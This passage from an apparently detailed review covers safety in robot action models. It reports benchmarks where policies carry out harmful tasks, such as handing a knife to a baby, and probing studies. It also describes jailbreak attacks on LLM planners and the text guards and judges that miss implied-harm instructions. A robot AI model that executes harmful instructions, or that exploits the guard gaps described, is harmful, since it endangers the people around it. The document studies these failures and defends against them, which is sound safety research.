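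The transcripts suggest that models often don't work out the consequences of a task while carrying it out. Models went along with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one wording per task and ran few trials for each combination of model and task. The drop in refusals was also not uniform. Both Claude models agreed in text every time a user asked them to stab a doll, the one directly violent task, but models controlling the gripper in simulation refused it in 18 of 35 trials.

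### The same movement with a different risk

With VLAs, it is harder to tell failure from caution. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing scenes that have a similar layout and need the same kind of movement, but only one of which is dangerous. For example, a robot might hand a baby a toy or a knife, or put a power bank on a tray or on a stove. If a policy can complete the safe task but doesn't complete the harmful one, clumsiness is a less likely explanation.

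The benchmark covers 51 risky situations in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and harm to people. The main tests use ten pairs. For each simulated run, the benchmark records whether the policy reached three stages:

- **Attempt.** The gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
- **Commit.** The gripper or the object it should be moving enters a critical region from which the outcome is imminent, such as the space just above a bin's opening. The robot doesn't need a firm grip for this to count.
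- **Success.** The simulator registers the task as complete. In a harmful scene, that means the harm has happened.

A run counts towards a stage only if it has passed the earlier ones. A policy that refuses by staying still never reaches the attempt stage, whereas one that drops the knife just before reaching the baby has committed to the act. Measuring only success would make both look equally safe.

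Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of ten safe tasks. The training contained no harmful instructions. As the policies became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the harmful ones. These are the averages over the ten pairs at the end of training, with the safe scene first:

| Policy | Attempt | Commit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54 / 43% | 14 / 13% | 7 / 6% |
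| VLA-Adapter | 73 / 70% | 53 / 44% | 25 / 22% |
| NORA | 82 / 69% | 68 / 50% | 28 / 23% |
| π0 | 86 / 80% | 66 / 61% | 36 / 33% |

The most skilled policy, π0, was also the most dangerous. OpenVLA-OFT did little harm, but it did little of anything else.

All four policies scored somewhat lower in the harmful scenes, but there is little evidence that caution was the reason. Once π0 had reached the commit stage, it finished about 55% of the safe tasks and 54% of the harmful ones, and the other policies showed no consistent drop at that point either. The gap arose before that stage, and unfamiliarity could explain it, because the harmful instructions were new to the policies while the safe ones had appeared in training. Separating the two explanations would require scenes that are unfamiliar but harmless.

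Success rates can also rank policies in the wrong order. When the task was to push a metal object into a power outlet, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%) but reached the commit stage more often (62% versus 46%).

The pattern held on a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues ran π0 on five groups of tasks, with 100 trials per instruction. For safety, they used a soft mannequin as the baby, an unplugged power strip and an unlit cigarette. The policy completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. It handed over the safe object in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%.

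Chen and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models have knowledge of harm and that robot training suppresses or bypasses it. Their evidence is that a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, recognised many of the same hazards from an image and the instruction. But none of the four policies uses that model as its backbone. Testing the explanation properly requires examining the internals of a policy and the model it came from.

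### Telling the robot why

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, did examine the model's internals. In their test, the danger also lies in the purpose of the task rather than in the objects. Each version of an instruction gives the robot the same ordinary task, such as turning on a stove, but a different reason for doing it. The reason is harmless in one version and harmful in three others, where the harm is implied, stated as a fact or given as the aim.

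A language model wrote 75 sets of reasons for five simulated kitchen tasks, and 51 passed checks by that model and a second one. All the versions were similar in length. Two people who didn't know which version they were reading saw harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied it and 10% of the harmless ones, so a careful reader could usually detect the intent from the text.

| Reason in the instruction | Tasks completed by π0.5 |
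|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 96.6% |
| Harm announced as the aim | 95.4% |

Each figure comes from 175 runs, so the largest difference is three runs. The stated purpose had no detectable effect on what the robot did.

OpenVLA-OFT completed the task in 19 of 20 runs when the instruction gave no reason, and in none of the 560 runs when it included one. Harmless reasons stopped it too, so these failures are not evidence of safety. The policy had trained on one fixed instruction per task. It still worked with short additions or 20 filler words, but not with a full sentence of explanation.

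External text monitors did not make up for the policies' insensitivity to harm, since they caught most explicitly harmful requests but few that only implied harm.

Karne and Balaji then compared each policy with the models it came from. OpenVLA-OFT descends from the language model Llama 2 by way of a vision-language model called Prismatic, and π0.5 descends from Gemma by way of PaliGemma. They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions and tested each probe on a task it had not seen. Their measure is the area under the ROC curve:

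$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful instruction a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The language models and vision-language models all scored 0.99 or 1.00. The robot policies scored lower, with these drops from the vision-language model:

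| Policy | Harm implied | Harm stated as a fact | Harm announced as the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In π0.5, a probe could still separate the most bluntly harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though the policy carried out the harmful ones as readily as any others. The model contained information about the harm in those requests, but the policy didn't use it. Some of that information may have been lost for subtler requests.

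A simpler baseline weakens this inference. A classifier that only counts which words occur in the instruction scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the near-perfect scores of the original models may reflect vocabulary instead of an understanding of harm. Karne and Balaji reply that vocabulary can't explain the drop, because every model received the same text. They are right, but the drop doesn't show what the robot training removed. The policies may have lost information about explanatory sentences in general, rather than about harm specifically. Probing for a harmless distinction, such as whether the reason mentions a dinner or a party, would help test this.

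Karne and Balaji note other limits. A lower probe score may mean that the information changed form or moved to other layers, rather than that it was lost. Both policies were also fine-tuned on the benchmark's own tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of robot training in general from that of this narrow final stage. The whole test took place in one simulated kitchen.

### Judging a scene is a different skill

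Much of the optimism about semantic safety is based on tests in which a model judges a situation without acting in it. The best known is ASIMOV, a benchmark that Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It contains 500,000 situations and three million instructions, which they generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also used AI to help write "constitutions", lists of rules for the model to apply. They report an alignment rate of 84.3% with the best constitution, higher than with human-written rules or no rules.

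*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes a second version, which adds generated videos and images with rules for the robot to obey. Its injury reports come from a US system that collects them from about 100 hospital emergency departments.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google's reasoning models did well on ASIMOV, and calls such results "some initial assurances" that the company's safety standards extend to robotics models. These results are about the models' judgment, and a model can correctly classify a knife near a baby as dangerous while the policy that moves the arm has no access to that classification. ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest benchmark in the series, comes closer to action but still tests the model that reasons and plans (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

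Even models that judge scenes well can refuse harmful requests less often when asked for a location instead of a verbal answer. Shayegani and colleagues turned the safety rules in the second version of ASIMOV into 164 harmful requests. The five models they tested refused an average of 43.8% of the requests when answering in words and 12.7% when asked for a location.

Judging a planned movement is harder still. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models the camera views, the robot's position and the numbers for its next movement, and asked whether the movement would cause a hazard. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5% on the 300 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. Many of the hazards were collisions and dropped objects, which depend on a few centimetres of travel, so general knowledge of what is dangerous would not have been enough.

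### World action models remain nearly untested

A world action model has even less refusal training to inherit than a VLA, because developers usually train its separate text encoder to represent sentences, not to decline requests. The video model might still have learned about harm from footage of fires and spills, and could in principle predict that a pan will catch fire. But the arm will still carry out the action that causes the fire unless another part of the system uses that prediction to stop it.

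The models may not predict harm either. Shan and colleagues point out that the demonstrations used to train these models rarely contain hazardous outcomes and that the training includes no measure of risk. In simulation, 27.0% of their own model's trials involved a hazardous event when it acted without an outside check. These were ordinary tasks that went wrong, so the figure doesn't measure whether the model would decline a harmful instruction.

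In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave harmful instructions to several world action models. They edited real robot images to include dangers such as a knife beside a hand, then recorded the movements each model proposed. DreamZero, Cosmos Policy, LingBot-VA and FastWAM all produced "unsafe" actions 100% of the time.

The result shows only that these models move when they should hold still, which nearly all the VLAs in the same test also did. Yin and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if any of its first six numbers exceeded 0.01 at any step, whatever the direction, so a robot that moved the knife away from the hand would fail. No robot or simulator carried out the movements, and the evaluation had no matched safe scenes to show whether the policies could do the tasks at all.

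World action models still seem to lack a paired test like HazardArena's, or one that varies only the stated reason. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) calls both physical and semantic safety "underexplored" in robots that use video models.

### Can safety sit in the weights?

If refusal doesn't carry over by itself, developers could train it into the policy or enforce it from outside. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training cannot work. They discuss software agents that move money and delete files, but their argument is general enough to apply to robots.

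They start from the difference between harmful text and harmful actions. A recipe for a weapon is harmful whoever reads it, so a model can learn to recognise it from the words alone. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on what the user has permitted. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that an action $a$ exercises and $A$ is the authority the user has granted, the action is acceptable only when

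$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

Li and Zhao argue that training on the text the model receives cannot teach it to respect $A$, because $A$ is not in that text. The model will instead learn surface signs of danger, such as alarming words. They cite a case in which an unmodified model refused to delete an account, while a version trained to resist manipulation carried out such deletions 78% of the time because the requests lacked the usual signs. They conclude that a separate mechanism with a record of the permissions should check each action.

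The core of this is sound. Suppose a harmless request and a harmful one give the policy exactly the same input $x$, perhaps because the danger lies in an unlabelled bottle. The policy then stops with the same probability in both cases:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid\text{harmful}) = P(\text{stop}\mid\text{harmless}) = P(\text{stop}\mid x)$$

A policy that blocked 90% of the harmful requests would also have to block 90% of the harmless ones. Training can't improve on this, though the robot could gather more information by looking again or asking. An outside check helps only if someone gives it information that the policy lacks. Li and Zhao list specifying permissions for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

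But missing information doesn't explain the failures in HazardArena or in the study by Karne and Balaji. The knife and the baby were in view, and most of the harmful purposes were clear to human readers. A policy could learn to stop in such cases, and adding demonstrations of refusal, one of the two remedies in HazardArena, sharply reduced harmful completions. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look or sound alike, as we would expect from Li and Zhao's argument about surface signs. So training can help, although by their argument it can't guarantee safety on its own.

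Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that safety should take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto a hand is not. A list of forbidden requests can't capture this difference, because the request may be reasonable until someone's hand is in the way. Robey and colleagues recommend written rules for the model, checks at several stages of the system, and training data with safety information. They treat training as one safeguard among several, which fits the evidence better than relying on training or outside enforcement alone.

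Barez (2026), one of the paper's authors, puts more weight on the outer layers. *AI robots can go rogue* calls for protections that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. But these protections cover only dangers that an engineer can define by position, speed or force. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* calls this action safety and separates it from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. For example, a robot could start a fire by putting a power bank on a hot stove without breaking any limit on position, speed or force.

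## Training and building robots that can decline or stop

A robot can decline a request by not starting, by holding still partway through, by putting an object back or by asking a person what to do. A chat model's refusal is complete once it is written, but a robot that stops partway through a task can leave a hazard, such as a pan of hot oil held in the air. Developers therefore have to decide both when the robot should decline and what it should do instead.

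Not starting is usually the safest choice because the robot touches nothing, but it leaves any existing danger in place, such as a pan smoking on the stove. If the robot is holding an object, staying still works only while the grip lasts, and it is wrong if the arm is pressing against someone. Returning an object takes more movement, and the robot could drop it or hit something on the way. Asking requires a way to output words and a person to answer, and the robot still needs something safe to do while it waits.

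### Waiting for an instruction

Current policies fail even in the simplest case, when they have no instruction and should stay still. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested five VLAs and a WAM in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. They counted a run as a non-start if the gripper touched nothing, completed nothing and stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting point. With an empty instruction, none of the six policies produced a non-start in any of 200 runs.

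Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94.0% of these runs. π0.5 had the highest rate, so when it failed with an empty prompt in the tests by Grant and colleagues, it was probably completing a different task.

The recordings give a policy no examples of waiting, and some developers even delete the moments when the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A sentence in the prompt.** They put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It stopped none of the policies, and one policy's success on genuine instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
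- **A gate.** Before the robot moves, the system computes the first action chunk twice, once with the instruction and once with an empty one. If the two differ by no more than random noise usually would, the arm stays still. In five policies, this held the arm in at least 96% of runs with empty or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of genuine ones. In π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let the arm move in 34% of runs with the instruction "xxx".
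- **Fine-tuning.** They replaced 15% of the training instructions with empty, neutral or random text, and set the target movement for those examples to zero.

Repeating the fine-tuning with three random seeds produced policies that never completed a task in 1,800 runs with empty or meaningless instructions. But the arm often drifted as small movements added up over each run. One policy kept the drift within 5 centimetres in at least 87.5% of runs for every kind of input, while another did so in only 1% of runs for one kind.

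The fine-tuned policies had learned to recognise a missing instruction but not an impossible one. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, they always moved, and they completed some other task in 66 to 70% of those runs.

### Demonstrations of refusal

A harmful instruction is harder to detect than an empty one, because it looks like any other task. Chen and colleagues, who built HazardArena's paired scenes, used a program to generate demonstrations of refusal. In each, the arm begins the harmful task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its resting position before harm becomes imminent. A motion planner computes the path, so nobody has to act out a dangerous task. For training, they mixed these demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary ones.

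| Policy | Training | Safe tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful runs reaching the commit stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

The drop at the commit stage means that the policies turned back or never came close, rather than failing at the last step.

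Failures remained in look-alike scenes, including handing an object to a baby and a dining task involving food. They largely disappeared for hazards with more distinctive scenes or wording, such as pushing metal into an outlet or placing something on a stove. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training works when the danger is easy to see or read, but is brittle when the danger depends on each object's role.

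On a physical arm, π0's harmful completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks rose from 46.0% to 47.4%. The number of trials in which it handed the dangerous object to the mannequin baby fell from 82 in 100 to none, so the confusion seen in simulation did not recur. Though the average for safe tasks barely changed, success rose from 37% to 55% in the cigarette tasks and fell from 42% to 35% in those involving valuables.

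These results don't show that the policy learned a general idea of harm. The refusal demonstrations seem to cover the same kinds of task as the test, so a policy could score well by learning which instructions were paired with turning back. Testing it on new hazards and on unfamiliar but harmless requests would help show which of these it learned.

### Stopping a task already under way

A danger may also appear after the robot has started. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals by language models controlling robots came mid-task, which suggests that the models rarely check for harm again once the robot is moving.

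Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested this stage by having one policy begin a task and then handing control to a second policy trained not to do it. The early handover comes ten control steps after the gripper first receives the command to close, and the later one comes halfway between that point and the end of the task. Some of the second policies did not turn on a stove when they had control from the start, but did so in nearly every run after an early handover and in every run after a later one.

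One of the tested policies had learned to return home, much as in HazardArena. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the arm from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of runs after an early handover and 100% after a later one. Its refusal demonstrations for the stove typically turned back before the point of the later handover, so it had little training in stopping from there. When it took over halfway through placing a wine bottle on a rack, it never finished the task, but the bottle or another object fell in 65% of runs, which a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed.

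*State-Aware Fallback Imitation* trains the policy to hold still at every stage of a prohibited task. It keeps the camera images and instruction from demonstrations of that task, but replaces each action chunk $A$ with a holding chunk $\bar{A}$. The holding chunk commands no arm motion and repeats the original chunk's first gripper command, so a closed gripper stays closed.

Training rescales each coordinate, so "not moving" is not always zero. If the recorded movements along one axis ran from −0.2 to 0.6 and are rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, staying still becomes −0.5. A target of 0 would teach the arm to move by 0.2 along that axis.

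The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,A)\sim\mathcal{D}_p}\,\ell\big(\hat{A}_\theta(x),\bar{A}\big)}_{\text{hold during the prohibited task}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,A)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\,\ell\big(\hat{A}_\theta(x),A\big)}_{\text{keep doing permitted tasks}}$$

Here $x$ is the policy's input, $\hat{A}_\theta(x)$ is the chunk it predicts, and $\ell$ is the average absolute difference between two chunks. The set $\mathcal{D}_p$ contains demonstrations of the prohibited task, and $\mathcal{D}_r$ contains demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

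Liu and colleagues trained the VLA OpenVLA-OFT this way for eleven simulated tasks, one prohibition at a time. After a handover, the original policy completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs and the retrained policies in 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. They also removed each part of the loss in turn, on two groups of tasks called Spatial and Object:

| Training | Prohibited task completed after handover (Spatial / Object) | Permitted tasks completed (Spatial / Object) |
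|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100.0 / 100.0% | 99.2 / 94.2% |
| Permitted tasks only | 99.7 / 100.0% | 98.3 / 96.7% |
| Holding only | 0.0 / 0.3% | 0.0 / 0.0% |
| Both parts | 3.4 / 0.3% | 96.9 / 93.1% |

The third row shows why training must include the permitted tasks. If the target in every example is to hold still, the policy can minimise the loss by holding still whatever the instruction, which makes it useless.

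The timing of the examples also matters. When the holding examples came only from before the gripper closed, the policy didn't complete the prohibited task when it ran from the start, but it completed the task after a handover in 100.0% of Spatial runs and 98.7% of Object runs. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task cut both figures to 0.6%.

All the Spatial failures came from one task, in which the arm had to move a bowl from between a plate and a ramekin. After a later handover, the policy completed it in 27.5% of runs. Doubling the observation time raised this to 37.5%, and by the end the gripper still touched the bowl in only 32.5% of runs. A policy that holds still for a few seconds may therefore move later.

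A scripted command to stay still did better, with no completions in any Spatial task. This is partly because Liu and colleagues selected only tasks in which the command worked. But the result suggests that a developer with a reliable signal to stop could just send that command. Training is more useful when there is no such signal, because the policy can recognise the task from its own camera images and instruction.

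The method doesn't recognise danger. A developer had to name each prohibited task and supply demonstrations of it, and the tasks were ordinary ones, such as placing a bottle on a rack. The main results come from one VLA, trained with one random seed and tested only in simulation. Liu and colleagues say that when an object is unstable or the arm is already touching someone, the robot may need to make a controlled movement, such as putting the object down, instead of stopping.

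### Limits on accumulated safety cost

A robot can also carry out an acceptable request dangerously, for example by knocking a knife off the counter on the way to the mug. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, addressed this with reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy earns a reward for completing tasks and incurs a cost for unsafe events, and training solves

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

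$J_r$ is the expected reward. The cost $c_i$ is 1 when action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ causes an unsafe event of type $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that gives later events slightly less weight, and $b_i$ is the limit. The five types of event are:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees
- damaging fragile things near the target
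- knocking down a precariously placed object
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Training enforces the limit by subtracting the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, which it updates as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - b)\big)$$

where $J_c$ is the current average cost and $\alpha$ is 0.035. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that a policy trained only for success had reached, or about 2.3 for the navigation task. If the robot averages a cost of 5.3, the weight rises by 0.035 × 3, or about 0.1, so unsafe events count for more in the next round. Once the average cost falls below the limit, the weight falls too.

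| Simulated task | Success, trained for success only → with cost limits | Average safety cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2 → 86.5% | 12.4 → 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2 → 92.8% | 7.1 → 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5 → 63.7% | 43.4 → 8.1 |

The paper's headline figures are an 83.58% reduction in cost and a 3.85% gain in success. The first matches the drop in total cost over the three tasks. The second seems to be a relative gain, since average success rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, or about three percentage points.

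A simpler method multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the reward. In the hardest task, a policy trained this way succeeded only 45% of the time and still had a cost of 18.2. Training in hazardous scenes was also necessary. A policy trained with the same limits in simple one-room scenes had a cost of 5.0 in the navigation task, compared with 1.9 for the full method.

On tasks that were almost impossible to complete, the policy trained only for success kept colliding with things and reached an average cost of 71.7. The policy with limits averaged 2.2, and it often moved very little once it had found no way to do the task.

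These limits apply to averages, so a policy can satisfy them and still have an occasional bad run. A light bump and a falling knife each add 1 to the total cost. Following an instruction to hand a knife to a baby would add nothing unless a developer had defined that event in advance. Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a two-armed physical robot, but only as a demonstration, and gave no success or cost figures.

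Later work changes parts of this method. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the adjustable weight but trains the policy inside a learned world model. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the cost limit with a second network that learns which situations are safe and controls which objective the policy trains on.

### Judges and guards outside the policy

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and have a separate model check its actions. Chen and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, for this check. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the intended action, such as "pour". It accepts or rejects the action at the start of the task and about every 20 control steps after that. If it rejects the action, the system holds the arm still.

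| Hazard | Harmful scenes flagged | Safe scenes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Harm to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemicals | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed every property hazard. In one example, it scored the risk of throwing away valuables at 0.1 out of 1 because it treated the act as harmless. To catch this hazard, the judge has to recognise that a ring or a wallet, unlike trash, does not usually belong in a bin.

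Each verdict took about three seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 75 centimetres. The system can also open the gripper when it stops the arm, which prevents further contact with the object but would drop a knife the robot was holding.

Karne and Balaji tested three text guards, each set to flag 1% of harmless chat prompts. The guards flagged 92 to 98% of bluntly harmful robot instructions but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. Even with thresholds adjusted for robot instructions, most guards let through at least half of the implied-harm runs unless they also flagged about 10% of harmless instructions.

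For planners, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guard called RoboGuard, which starts from written rules such as "do not harm humans". A language model applies the rules to the robot's current map and turns them into logical constraints. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, a rule against collisions might become

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 2})$$

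where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". A conventional program then checks the planner's steps against all the constraints, much as a static checker examines generated code, and replaces a plan that breaks any of them. The language model never receives the user's request, so a manipulative prompt can't influence it directly.

Ravichandran and colleagues attacked the planner with prompts designed to get around its refusals. The guard reduced the share of these attacks that produced unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see the guard's internal state and adapt, 5.2% succeeded. On a physical wheeled robot, the guard stopped every attack across 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe tasks.

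The final check guarantees that a plan satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. In some failures, the language model wrote the wrong constraints, for instance when it needed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. The guard also depends on an accurate map, since it can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it prevents | What it needs in advance | Cost to ordinary tasks | Tested on a physical robot? |
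|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before starting | Acting on an empty or meaningless instruction | A threshold measured for each policy | Blocks 0–5% of genuine instructions in five policies, 22% in π0.5 | No |
| Fine-tuning to wait | The same, though the arm may drift | Recordings with the instruction removed | Little: 91.5–95.0% success, against 92.5% without it | No |
| Refusal demonstrations | Harmful tasks like those in training | Harmful instructions and a program that generates refusals | None on average | Yes, 100 trials per instruction |
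| State-Aware Fallback Imitation | Finishing a named task, even after it has begun | Demonstrations of that task, and a check that holding still is safe | 0.7 to 2.3 points of success | No |
| Limits on safety cost | Defined accidents during any task | A definition of each accident and a simulator where it can happen | None; success rose slightly | Demonstration only |
| Vision-language judge | Harm that the judge recognises in the scene or instruction | A capable model, but no training of the policy | About 10% false alarms, 33% for fire | No |
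| Rule-based guard for planners | Plans that break written rules | Rules, a list of the robot's functions and an accurate map | None in ten safe tasks | Yes, on a wheeled robot |

The small drops in performance on ordinary tasks were measured mostly on tasks that resemble the training data, so a robot in a home may stop for no good reason more often than these results suggest.

Some of these methods could compensate for each other's weaknesses. The vision-language judge can react to a hazard that nobody listed, but its stop command may make the robot drop what it is holding. A policy trained to hold keeps its grip, but only during tasks that a developer has prohibited. A system could use the judge to decide when to stop, then use a trained or scripted hold to control the arm. It would still have the judge's three-second delay and could still miss risks to property. None of these studies tested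 such a combination.
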